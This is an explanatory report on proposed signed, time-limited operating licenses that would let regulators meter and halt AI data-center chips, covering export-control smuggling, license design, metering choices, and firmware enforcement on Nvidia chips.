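# Signed, Time-Limited Operating Licenses for AI Chips

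## What an operating license for an AI chip is and what it is meant to do

An operating license for an AI chip is a small signed file that allows one specific chip to do a set amount of work or run for a set time. "AI chip" here means a data-center processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A regulator or some other authority issues the file, and the chip checks it. Once the chip has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new license. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip can check the license without a network connection. The authority can end a chip's use by no longer issuing licenses for it, without having to find the chip or send it anything. The scheme is still a proposal, and it grew out of a weakness in American export controls.

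### Why governments look to the chip

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computation. Data and algorithms can be copied, but chips have to be manufactured, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML among the suppliers of manufacturing equipment, and note that such firms are mostly in countries allied with the United States. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could target them and leave nearly all other chips unaffected. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes the same case from three properties of computing power. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings and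 a lot of electricity, excludable because a seller can withhold chips, and quantifiable because one can count the operations.

Nearly all of this leverage comes before the sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and exporters check each buyer against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist. A smuggler can evade that check by setting up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Investigators may need years to expose the company and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and later shipped them to China.

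Once AI chips have left the country, officials know little about them. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist, a former engineer who works on technology policy, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), referring to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Officials may soon know more, because Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud firms to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a firm has and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But the tool is a light program on the customer's servers and has no remote off switch, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. An official who learns from it that a thousand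 chips have vanished still has no way to stop them from running.

### Signatures, firmware and attestation

The operating license relies on techniques that ordinary phones already use. When a phone downloads an update, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the file comes from the phone's maker. The maker has a pair of linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every phone. To sign the update, the maker feeds the file and the private key into a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of data, the signature, which it sends with the file. The phone then feeds the file, the signature and the public key into a matching procedure, and the check either passes or fails. If even one character of the file has changed, the check fails. In practice, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes, even if they know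 the public key, so the maker can safely put the public key into millions of phones.

Firmware, the low-level code that the manufacturer supplies and that runs on the device beneath the operating system and apps, does much of this checking. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that mechanisms of this kind keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone.

Attestation uses signatures in the opposite direction. The phone has its own private key and signs a report about itself, such as which software it is running. A bank's server can then check the report before it allows a payment. Google does something similar in its data centers to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips there.

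An operating license is a file, signed by the authority, that names the chip and its allowance. Firmware on the chip checks the signature against the authority's public key. Everything the check needs is in the file or on the chip, so the file can arrive over a network or on a memory stick. Before issuing the next license, the authority may want evidence that the chip runs the firmware that makes this check, which attestation can provide.

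### Operating licenses and export licenses

An operating license is data that the chip itself reads. It is easy to confuse with an export license, which is what "license" already means in this field. An export license is a government's permission for a seller to ship goods to a certain buyer or country. People read it, and courts and officials enforce it, but the chip works equally well whether or not one was granted. O'Gara and colleagues state explicitly that an operating license is unrelated to export approval.

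A government could still use an operating license to enforce the terms of an export license. CNAS suggested in *Secure, Governable Chips* that exported chips might carry an early form of operating license linked to those terms, so that a buyer who broke them would lose the use of the chips. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he similarly wanted to keep chips from starting up unless they had proper licenses under export controls.

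The operating license works more like the product key that unlocks paid software. Intel On Demand is a precedent in hardware, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor. It shows that a chip can make its functions depend on a license, but it is much weaker evidence that an operating license would resist attack. Smugglers would have more reason to crack an operating license, since doing so could give them thousands of working AI chips rather than save them the price of a processor feature. CNAS itself cautions that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

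### Why the chip stops by default

A remote off switch would not stop a chip that never receives the shutdown command. Under this seemingly simpler alternative to licenses, chips would run freely until the authority sent a signed command to shut them down. The owners a government most wants to stop have the strongest reasons to block that command. They can disconnect the data center from outside networks, filter out the command before it reaches the servers, or keep the machines in a shielded room that radio signals cannot enter.

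Location checks have the same gap. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls them a key proposal for strengthening export enforcement. A chip that fails to answer a check gives investigators a lead, but it keeps computing while they follow it up.

Under offline licensing, a chip stops by default unless it receives a valid license, so the owner cannot keep it running by hiding it or cutting its cables, which are easy ways to block a message. The owner must instead obtain a genuine license, forge a signature, or defeat the check on the chip itself. Forging a signature is infeasible if the authority guards its private key properly, and an owner who obtains licenses by deceit must deceive the authority again at each renewal. The scheme's value therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to defeat the check on the chip.

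Stopping by default has costs of its own, beginning with delay. A refusal takes effect only when the chip has used up what it already has:

longest time to stop = allowance left on the current license + unused licenses in store

A chip with ten days left on its license, whose owner has saved two more licenses of thirty days each, can run for seventy days after the authority decides to cut it off. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, foresaw such stockpiling and proposed that regulators require attested proof that an owner has used the old licenses before they issue more. Shorter licenses would also reduce the delay, but they mean more renewals, and at every renewal a clerical mistake or an outage at the regulator's office could idle the chips of an owner who has done nothing wrong. Unlike a failed remote off switch, which leaves a chip running when it should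 stop, a failed license system idles chips that should run. O'Gara and colleagues treat the size of each license's allowance as an open question.

### Four proposed uses

Most of the interest so far has been in stolen and smuggled chips. A stolen chip would work only until its allowance ran out. A smuggler could do a little better by continuing to apply for licenses. Suppose that the 2,400 chips from the Malaysian case had needed operating licenses. The shell company could have claimed that the chips were still in Malaysia and sent the license files on to China, because checking a signature doesn't reveal where a chip is. But it would have had to repeat the lie at every renewal for as long as the chips were to run, and Petrie notes that if a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing them. An operating license therefore gives the regulator a way to penalize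 smuggling that has been detected, but does little to detect it. This matters for proposals such as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which lists offline licensing as a way to enforce limits on who may use a chip or where. To enforce those limits, the authority would need some other way to learn who is using the chip or where it is.

A second purpose is to hold an owner to a compute cap, an upper limit on computation. Existing rules rely on what owners report. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. Licenses would set a ceiling that does not depend on reporting. If the authority grants the owner's *n* chips allowances of *a*<sub>1</sub>,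 *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub> for the year, the owner's total cannot exceed their sum, provided the meters are accurate and the owner has no unlicensed chips elsewhere.

However, a license's allowance covers any kind of work, so it can't limit training alone. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, so 10,000 such chips reach the EU's threshold in 29 days. To be certain that their owner trained no model above the threshold that year, an authority relying on licenses alone would have to grant each chip less than a month of full use. The owner would then lose the other eleven months of use, even for work such as answering customers' questions. Licenses therefore suit a cap on an owner's total computation better than a cap on a single training run.

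Regulators could also use licenses to stop AI chips in an emergency. Petrie suggests that if a developer found very dangerous capabilities in a new model, regulators could withhold licenses from many owners at once. This would work even on data centers that no signal reaches, but chips could keep running until their existing allowances ran out, and harmless work would stop along with the dangerous work. CNAS's working paper mentions a more routine benefit, which is that an authority could require owners to install security fixes before it renews their licenses.

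The most ambitious use of licenses is to back an international agreement. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which each side suspects the other of breaking the rules and races ahead so as not to fall behind. If neither side's chips could exceed an agreed limit, each would have less to fear from complying. Ramiah and colleagues build on this idea in their proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which, according to Ansari, combines caps on operations, offline licensing and chip registries. CNAS also saw a supporting role for licenses in such agreements, as a sanction against an owner who refuses a legally required check on how the chips are used. But licenses would be hardest to enforce between rivals, because the party tempted to cheat would be a state with its own laboratories and the chips on its own soil. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most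 are also the least mature.

### Where the proposal came from

In October 2023, as it tightened controls on chip exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to keep exported chips from training large models with dangerous capabilities. As an incentive, chips with such safeguards might be exempted from the controls. The bureau gave the example of capping communication between a set of up to 256 AI chips and anything outside it at 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. This would make it hard to join many sets into one large training cluster.

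Licenses entered the discussion in January 2024, in two reports. The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, used the term "operating licenses" and sketched a hardened security module that would block any chip without a current license. The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, divided offline licensing into a license, a meter that counts use, and an action that slows or stops the chip. Both reports broadly surveyed mechanisms that could be built into a chip. In April 2024, Petrie focused on licensing and worked out the simplest version he could, a firmware update for chips that already have certain common security features. He roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

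More than two years later, nobody has publicly shown one at work on AI chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but without working prototypes. As of early December 2026, no government is known to license the operation of AI chips in this way. The closest any has come is a lawmaker's plan. Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

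## Choosing what the license counts and what happens when it runs out

An operating license can be a very short file. The example in Petrie's 2024 design allows one chip to run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles and contains little else. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits, and a modern AI chip runs more than a billion cycles per second.

### What is in the license

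Petrie's license has four parts: the chip's identity number, a number for the license, the allowance, and the regulator's signature. Without the identity number, an owner could load one license onto thousands of chips. The firmware therefore compares the identity number in the license with one stored on the chip, and the stored number has to be very hard to alter.

The license number stops the owner from loading the same file again every week. The firmware accepts a license only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before, so the chip needs a record of used numbers that the owner cannot erase. If the owner loads license 8 before license 7 by mistake, the chip will never accept license 7.

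The allowance is the number of cycles the license adds to the meter. In Petrie's design, the firmware rejects unreasonable allowances, such as negative numbers, which badly written code can misread as very large positive ones. The signature covers the other three parts together, so an owner can't raise the allowance from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> or reuse one license's signature on another. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects it from replacement.

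The file contains no date, owner, location or purpose. Petrie suggests that a regulator could ask for some of these details in the application, but the chip does not use them.

### What the meter counts

The authority also has to decide what the allowance measures. The table compares six quantities, most of them from a list that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from the January 2024 RAND report.

| The meter counts | What this tracks | What it misses |
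|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | How much work the chip does in each cycle |
| Calendar time | The date | Whether anyone used the chip at all |
| Arithmetic operations | The matrix multiplication that makes up most AI work | Operations on any circuit without a meter |
| Memory traffic | Movement of a model's weights, intermediate results and data | Work that reuses data already on the chip |
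| Traffic between chips | Training or running a model across many chips | Work that fits on one chip |
| Energy | How hard the hardware is working | The purpose of the work and the chip's efficiency |

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles. Cycles are the closest stand-in for how long a chip has been in use, and time in use is easy to write into a rule. Counting them also suits his aim of only switching chips on or off, without controlling what the chips do. All AI chips can count their clock cycles. A chip also probably contains several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and treat a disagreement as a sign of tampering.

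Counting cycles has a weakness, because a cycle isn't a fixed amount of work. In one cycle an AI chip may carry out hundreds of thousands of operations or, while it waits for data, almost none. Owners with a limited number of cycles would have a reason to do more work in each. That hardly matters if a regulator only wants stolen chips to stop working, but a regulator who wants to cap computation would do better to count operations directly.

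Counting operations is hard because AI chips have separate circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which suits high-accuracy work, and integer arithmetic, which suits high-speed work. A meter on only one circuit would not count any work the owner moved to the other. The regulator would also have to decide whether a quick, low-precision operation counts as much as a slower, more precise one.

A license could count traffic between chips, since large training runs depend on it. A license that allowed many cycles but little traffic would leave a chip useful for small jobs but nearly useless in a big cluster. However, companies also spread large models over several chips to answer customers' questions, and training needs less traffic than it used to. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the full proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025)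 cite DeepMind research in which training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They prefer operations as the trigger for a pause and would keep memory and interconnect measures for secondary checks, because these measures are complex and vary widely.

Chips already count most of these things. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over its links. Engineers use such counters to find faults and slow code, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. A license meter would have to be protected from the owner and reset only in permitted cases, such as a renewal. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest way to meter use on the chip, but also the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

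O'Gara and colleagues see two advantages in using several meters. The regulator could shift the limit to another quantity if AI development came to depend on different resources, and anyone who physically interfered with one meter would have to make the other readings match. Petrie adds that the owner must lose something when the readings don't match, such as the rest of the current allowance, or the comparison won't deter anyone. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would face the same penalty. For a first version, it seems sensible to measure the allowance in cycles and use the other counters as a cross-check.

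### A limit in cycles is not an expiry date

At 1.75 GHz, or 1.75 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example license lasts less than a week:

10<sup>15</sup> cycles ÷ 1.75 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second ≈ 571,429 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

The license's 6.6 days of use begin only when the owner loads it, so a file issued in January and loaded in December still gives the full amount. An owner who runs the chip at half speed gets about 13 days. In Petrie's minimal design, the chip loses any remaining allowance when the power goes off, so an owner whose power failed two days after loading would lose 4.6 days of use. To keep the allowance through a power cut, the chip would need rewritable memory that nobody can alter from outside.

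For a license to expire on a certain day, the chip needs a reliable source for the date. It can't rely on the clock of the server it is plugged into, because the owner controls the server and could set that clock back. O'Gara and colleagues propose a real-time clock, which keeps the actual time instead of counting from the last start-up. It would need power even during shipping and storage, for instance from a battery inside a protective enclosure. It would also have to correct for temperature and pressure, and resist attempts to slow it down by tampering with its surroundings or power supply. The chip could then reject a license after a stated day, so a stockpile of expired licenses would be useless.

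Petrie's firmware design does not rely on accurate timekeeping. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) does list it as a requirement, but for a more ambitious system built around an added processor that monitors the AI chip from within a secure enclosure.

### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

When the meter in Petrie's design reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another license. If there is none, it reports an error and does no further work. O'Gara and colleagues also describe milder responses, in which the chip slows down overall or restricts a single function, such as memory transfers.

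Ma and Forzani (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* for slowing a chip down instead of shutting it off, because a full shutdown also stops harmless programs on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They were concerned with misbehaving AI models, but the same circuits could also slow chips whose owners lack a license. They simulated an Nvidia A100 doing the kind of arithmetic language models use to answer a prompt, then restricted one part of the chip at a time.

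The effect depended on the task. The L2 cache stores recently used data and is shared across the chip. Making it eight times slower to respond cut performance by 80% when the model was generating an answer, but made almost no difference when it was reading the prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80% during reading and barely affected generating. If a license triggered only one of these restrictions, the owner could still use the chip for the task it barely affected.

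An 80% cut is also a weak sanction against someone with many chips, since five slowed chips match one licensed chip. A much lower fallback, say 1% of normal speed, would come close to stopping a small owner, because a day's work would take 100 days. But 100,000 unlicensed chips running at 1% still match 1,000 licensed ones. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at full speed, the slowed chips would together pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 290 days. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to count this leftover computation or set the fallback to zero for large owners.

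In a large training run, slowing a chip down is nearly as disruptive as stopping it. The chips typically exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest, so a single chip running at 1% of its normal speed can hold up thousands of others. A better argument for a slow fallback mode is that it gives the owner time to save unfinished work. Honest owners would benefit more from loading licenses in advance, and Petrie recommends that chips be able to store several.

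### Turning a compute cap into licenses

Suppose that a regulator wants to hold an owner to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This was the level above which a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. Suppose too that each chip runs at 1.75 GHz and sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The figures are illustrative, but they give a sense of scale:

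10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds ÷ 571,429 seconds per license ≈ 437,500 licenses

The result depends on the assumed speed. A chip like the H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. An owner who reached that peak would need only 175,000 licenses to hit the cap. A regulator who counts cycles but wants a firm limit on operations must assume the peak, which leaves a typical owner with 40% of the computation the cap was meant to allow.

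An exact count of operations would fix that problem, but the allowance would still cover any kind of work. The 437,500 licenses could keep 100,000 chips busy for 29 days on a single training run or on thousands of unrelated jobs. A company running 100,000 chips all year would use about 5.5 million licenses. A training run at the cap would account for 8% of them, and the licensing records would not distinguish it from the company's other work.

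Limits on individual chips don't solve this. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn of task splitting, in which an owner cuts a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit. The regulator would need to know which chips were working together, and a license for one chip doesn't contain that information.

Measurements from outside the chip help somewhat. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But those results came from cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on owners who disguise their work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

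A more direct method would attach a record of the computation to the data itself. In a scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues take from a 2024 proposal by Petrie and others, each AI chip is paired with a secure processor. The processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result the chip passes on, stating how much computation went into it. Auditors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and add up the computation, regardless of which chips did the work. This would give the total computation used to train a finished model, which a cap on training requires, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the hardware to take several more years of research.

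### Renewing only on evidence of use

Petrie and Aarne describe a remedy that might work without new hardware. The regulator would issue further licenses only once auditors had received evidence that the owner was using the chips within the rules. The chip would still enforce only an allowance, and the auditors would judge what the owner did with it.

The evidence could come from software on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips. The software would run in a trusted execution environment to make the evidence hard to fake. This is a hardware feature that protects a program from the machine's operator and can attest to which program is running. Petrie and Aarne say the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on records of this kind to show how a developer trained a model.

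In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that auditors need evidence about both declared and undeclared work. For declared work, auditors must be able to confirm that the owner produced the models as claimed and that the models have any properties the rules require. They must also be able to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centers and in hidden ones.

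Licensing records could help auditors check known data centers, because they set a total that the declared work has to match. If an owner's chips had used 437,500 licenses and the declared jobs accounted for 300,000, auditors would ask about the other 137,500. The records would not help with a hidden data center whose chips never needed a license.

The size of each allowance determines whether the regulator can use a review to prevent a violation or only to punish it. In the example above, 100,000 chips need 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With 6.6-day licenses and no spare licenses stored, the regulator would have four chances to refuse renewal during the run, the first when it was 23% complete. With 30-day licenses, the run would finish before the first review.

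This remedy gives the regulator a great deal of power, because the same body could demand evidence and disable the chips of anyone whose evidence it judged inadequate. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also expect that owners will be able to get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. In the meantime, auditors could get some assurance from whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which take relatively little preparation.

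### What a fixed cap buys each year

Even with accurate meters and honest audits, a cap on computation becomes weaker as methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, and controls can weaken even though the policy hasn't changed.

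Ma and Forzani reported in July 2026 that AI accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 4% to 45% within roughly a year. They also reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since mid-2024. These gains don't measure how much more AI can do under a fixed cap on computation, because developers have also been using more computation. Ansari estimates that training computation for leading models doubles about every six months.

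If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that first took 437,500 licenses would take about 146,000 after one year and 16,000 after three. The original number would keep about 7,900 chips running for a year, while 16,000 would run only about 300. A rule written for a few giant companies would then have to cover any firm with a few hundred chips.

The objection is therefore right about a cap that a regulator sets once and never revises. Licenses make a cap easier to revise, since the regulator can reduce the allowance at the next renewal without changing anything on the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly review the cap using broad capability tests. When a new model matched the previous best with less computation, the panel could lower the cap, keeping a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

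There is also pressure to raise thresholds, and Ansari cites a recommendation to increase the EU's tenfold, to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the largest models has to rise as those models grow, whereas a cap meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall, so one number can't serve both purposes.

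A lower cap covers more owners, which makes the cost of enforcement hard to contain. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Signing licenses qualifies, because a computer can sign a million almost as easily as a thousand, but reviewing evidence and inspecting data centers do not. Sytsma expects measures that raise the cost of acquiring AI, such as export controls, to give governments a limited period to prepare. He thinks they should use it to build defenses and to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm, since those inputs may stay scarce after the models themselves have spread.

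## Checking the license in firmware

A limit on computation works only if the chip won't run without a license. Petrie's 2024 design enforces this in firmware, which the manufacturer can change without redesigning the chip. The steps of the license check are simple, but the owner can try to skip one by using their control over the chip's power, its server and most of the software around it.

### From start-up to shutdown

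Each time the owner switches the chip on, it goes through the sequence that Petrie sets out:

1. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuses to start if the check fails. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The firmware looks for a license in memory that keeps its contents without power. If it finds none, the chip does no work.
3. The firmware checks the license's identity number, license number, allowance and signature.
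4. The firmware records the license number, so that the license counts as used.
5. The firmware adds the allowance to the meter, and the chip starts work.
6. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 2.

The firmware has to record the license before the chip starts work. Otherwise, an owner could use most of the allowance, cut the power just before the firmware recorded the license, and load the same license again. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to expect power cuts timed this way.

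The license files can be stored in ordinary memory, because any change to them would invalidate the signature, but the record of used licenses needs much better protection.

### What the chip must already have

The design depends on four features. Secure boot stops the owner from loading firmware that leaves out the license check, and rollback protection stops the owner from loading old firmware that never had the check. The chip also needs permanent memory and an identity number, neither of which the owner can alter. Petrie rates attestation, extra meters and tamper evidence as useful but less important.

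Rollback protection is necessary because firmware signatures don't expire. Firmware that Nvidia signed before licensing existed would otherwise still pass secure boot. The chip therefore stores a minimum version number, which can only increase, and won't run firmware with a lower one.

Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes such a scheme for the company's automotive chips. The chip keeps the minimum version number in fuse memory, where each bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. At start-up, the chip compares this minimum with the version number in the signed part of the firmware. If the firmware's number is lower, the chip abandons the normal start. Otherwise the firmware runs, and if its number is higher than the minimum, the chip can burn more fuses to raise the minimum.

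Fuses are an inefficient way to count. An ordinary binary counter resets a bit when it goes from one (01) to two (10), but a burned fuse can't be reset. After leaving the factory, the automotive chips therefore burn one fuse for each step. 32 fuses can count only to 32, while 32 ordinary bits could count past four billion.

### What Nvidia documents for the H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100, lists secure boot, rollback protection and remote attestation (Nvidia, 2024). A security component on the card checks the firmware before letting the processor start from it. Petrie infers that the H100 has every feature he considers essential, since rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the minimum firmware version. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of that storage is free for recording licenses.

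According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a small security processor inside the chip starts first, running code that nobody can change. It checks the signature on a second program, which then checks and loads the firmware that manages the chip. The sequence is the same on Hopper, the H100's generation, and on its successor, Blackwell. The license check could plausibly go into the managing firmware, because that firmware already handles start-up and allocates the chip's resources.

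Nvidia's account of both generations is consistent with this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the chip runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and that hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. It lists rollback attacks among the threats the design addresses but excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which matter a great deal when the attacker owns the chip.

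The H100 also has a fixed identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, and that only one of the chip's security processors can read it. A license could name the chip by the matching public key, which the owner can safely send to a regulator.

Evidence suggests that fuses in a Hopper chip can change after the sale. Nvidia uses them to switch off faulty memory channels during diagnostics, which keeps an otherwise working chip in service. The repair changes the measurements in the chip's attestation report, and older drivers reject the report as a mismatch. If license records appeared in those measurements, every new license would change them too, and the regulator's software would have to allow for this to avoid wrongly flagging honest owners.

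Outsiders can't tell how easily a license check would fit into this system. Nvidia leaves much of the H100's design undocumented, so Gu and colleagues studied the chip by intercepting messages between its parts. Public sources conflict on which processor inside the chip produces the attestation report.

### Old firmware

Gu and colleagues found that driver software on the server sends the H100 several signed firmware programs at each startup. The owner controls the server and can choose which signed version it sends. If the chip still accepts firmware released before licensing was introduced, the owner can run that version and never need a license.

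The manufacturer therefore has to give the licensing firmware a higher version number and raise the minimum version to match. It can do this in the factory for new chips, but for chips already sold, the owner has to install an update. The H100 brief describes rollback protection for firmware stored on the card. If the license check were in a program that the server sends, designers would have to confirm that the protection covers that program too.

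Installing new firmware doesn't necessarily raise the minimum version the chip will accept. An owner could install the licensing firmware, send the regulator an accurate attestation report that it was running, and reinstall the old version later that day, since its signature is still valid.

On Nvidia's automotive chips, the minimum firmware version can lag behind even without deceit. The chips raise it only if the company that built the system has opted in and the voltage and temperature are suitable. Otherwise the chip continues starting up and tries again next time. Some chips hold two copies of the firmware and raise the minimum only as far as the older copy allows. Each chip then reports whether the update succeeded, failed or never took place.

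For this reason, Petrie wants the attestation report to include the stored minimum, and suggests that manufacturers add it if it isn't there. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists a firmware security version number among the items one of its network cards reports, but if that number describes only the firmware now running, it doesn't prove that the card would refuse an older release.

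Some older AI chips can't provide a firmware report. When a security component ran short, Nvidia offered variants of the A100 and several other cards without it. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation. Their owners could raise the minimum firmware version but couldn't prove it with a signed report, so a regulator would need to know which variant each owner had bought.

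### Reused and shared licenses

The license number prevents reuse only if the owner can't erase the record of it. Ordinary flash memory, the rewritable kind in memory sticks, is a poor place for that record because an owner could copy its contents before loading a license, use up the allowance, and then restore the copy. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old record has a valid signature too.

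Petrie proposes recording licenses in the same kind of fuse memory that stores the minimum firmware version. Restoring a saved copy of the memory can't return a burned fuse to 0. The chip already depends on fuse memory for rollback protection, so using it for licenses doesn't add another component to trust.

An attacker might still stop the fuse from burning. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) notes, in a footnote to a later design, that this kind of memory needs a high-voltage source, which an attacker may be able to disable. The firmware should therefore read the fuse back and refuse to add the allowance unless the fuse has changed. The automotive chips are less strict and carry on when conditions are wrong for burning. That is reasonable in a car, where a delayed security update is usually a smaller problem than failing to start, but on a licensed chip it would let an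 owner reuse one license forever.

Sharing one license among many chips is easier to prevent, because it works only if the owner can change a chip's identity number. For a chip without a fixed identity, Petrie suggests generating a random number and storing it in protected memory. The owner must still be able to read the number to apply for licenses.

### Work that avoids the check

Even a correct license check can fail to enforce the allowance if the firmware runs it too rarely. If the firmware compared the meter with the allowance only when a new job began, an owner could start one very long job and keep it running for months after the allowance ran out. Petrie recommends tying the check to frequent operations that the owner can't easily disable.

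The H100's operating modes make this harder. Owners can split the chip into as many as seven isolated parts, each with its own memory and computing circuits, so the meter and the halt must cover all of them. Customers can also turn on confidential computing, which protects their data from whoever operates the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the full version of this mode disables the performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the customer is doing. A license meter that relied on those counters might stop counting whenever the owner turned the mode on. A separate count of clock cycles would avoid this problem and reveal very little about the work.

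The chip also has to stop when the firmware commands it to. Petrie gives no general defense against a failure to stop, because the right one depends on how a particular chip halts. If the firmware only refused new jobs, for example, a job already under way could continue. In his 2025 hardware design, many small circuits directly block functions the chip needs. He recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for computing or moving data passes through several of these circuits. A firmware update can't add such circuits, so it must rely on the chip's existing means of stopping.

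### A flaw in a signed release

A manufacturer's signature proves where firmware came from, but the firmware may still contain mistakes. Suppose version 12 has a bug that lets owners skip the license check, and Nvidia fixes it in version 13. Owners can keep running version 12 on any chip whose minimum accepted version is still 12. Petrie warns that a single bad release could be exploitable indefinitely on chips that never move past it.

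Withholding licenses does little to stop an owner who is exploiting the bug, because that owner no longer needs to renew. A regulator can tell owners to install version 13, which fixes the bug, before their next renewal, but only those who cooperate will install it.

Most of the effort therefore has to go into finding flaws before release. Petrie recommends thorough testing, outside audits, and attempts by independent researchers to break the system. He notes that chip companies may have other priorities, such as keeping costs down and minimizing disruption to customers. He also proposes paying researchers who report flaws privately, and suggests that manufacturers might fund these payments, which would give the manufacturers a reason to get the firmware right.

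The code for a license check can be short, which usually leaves fewer places for mistakes. The firmware reads a small file, makes a few comparisons, checks one signature and runs a counter. A flaw elsewhere in the same firmware could still let an attacker reach the check.

### How many licenses fit in fuse memory

Recording licenses in fuses is safer than using flash, but a chip may soon run out of them. Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license uses one bit, the number of spare bits limits how short the licenses can be:

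average length of a license = service life ÷ spare fuse bits

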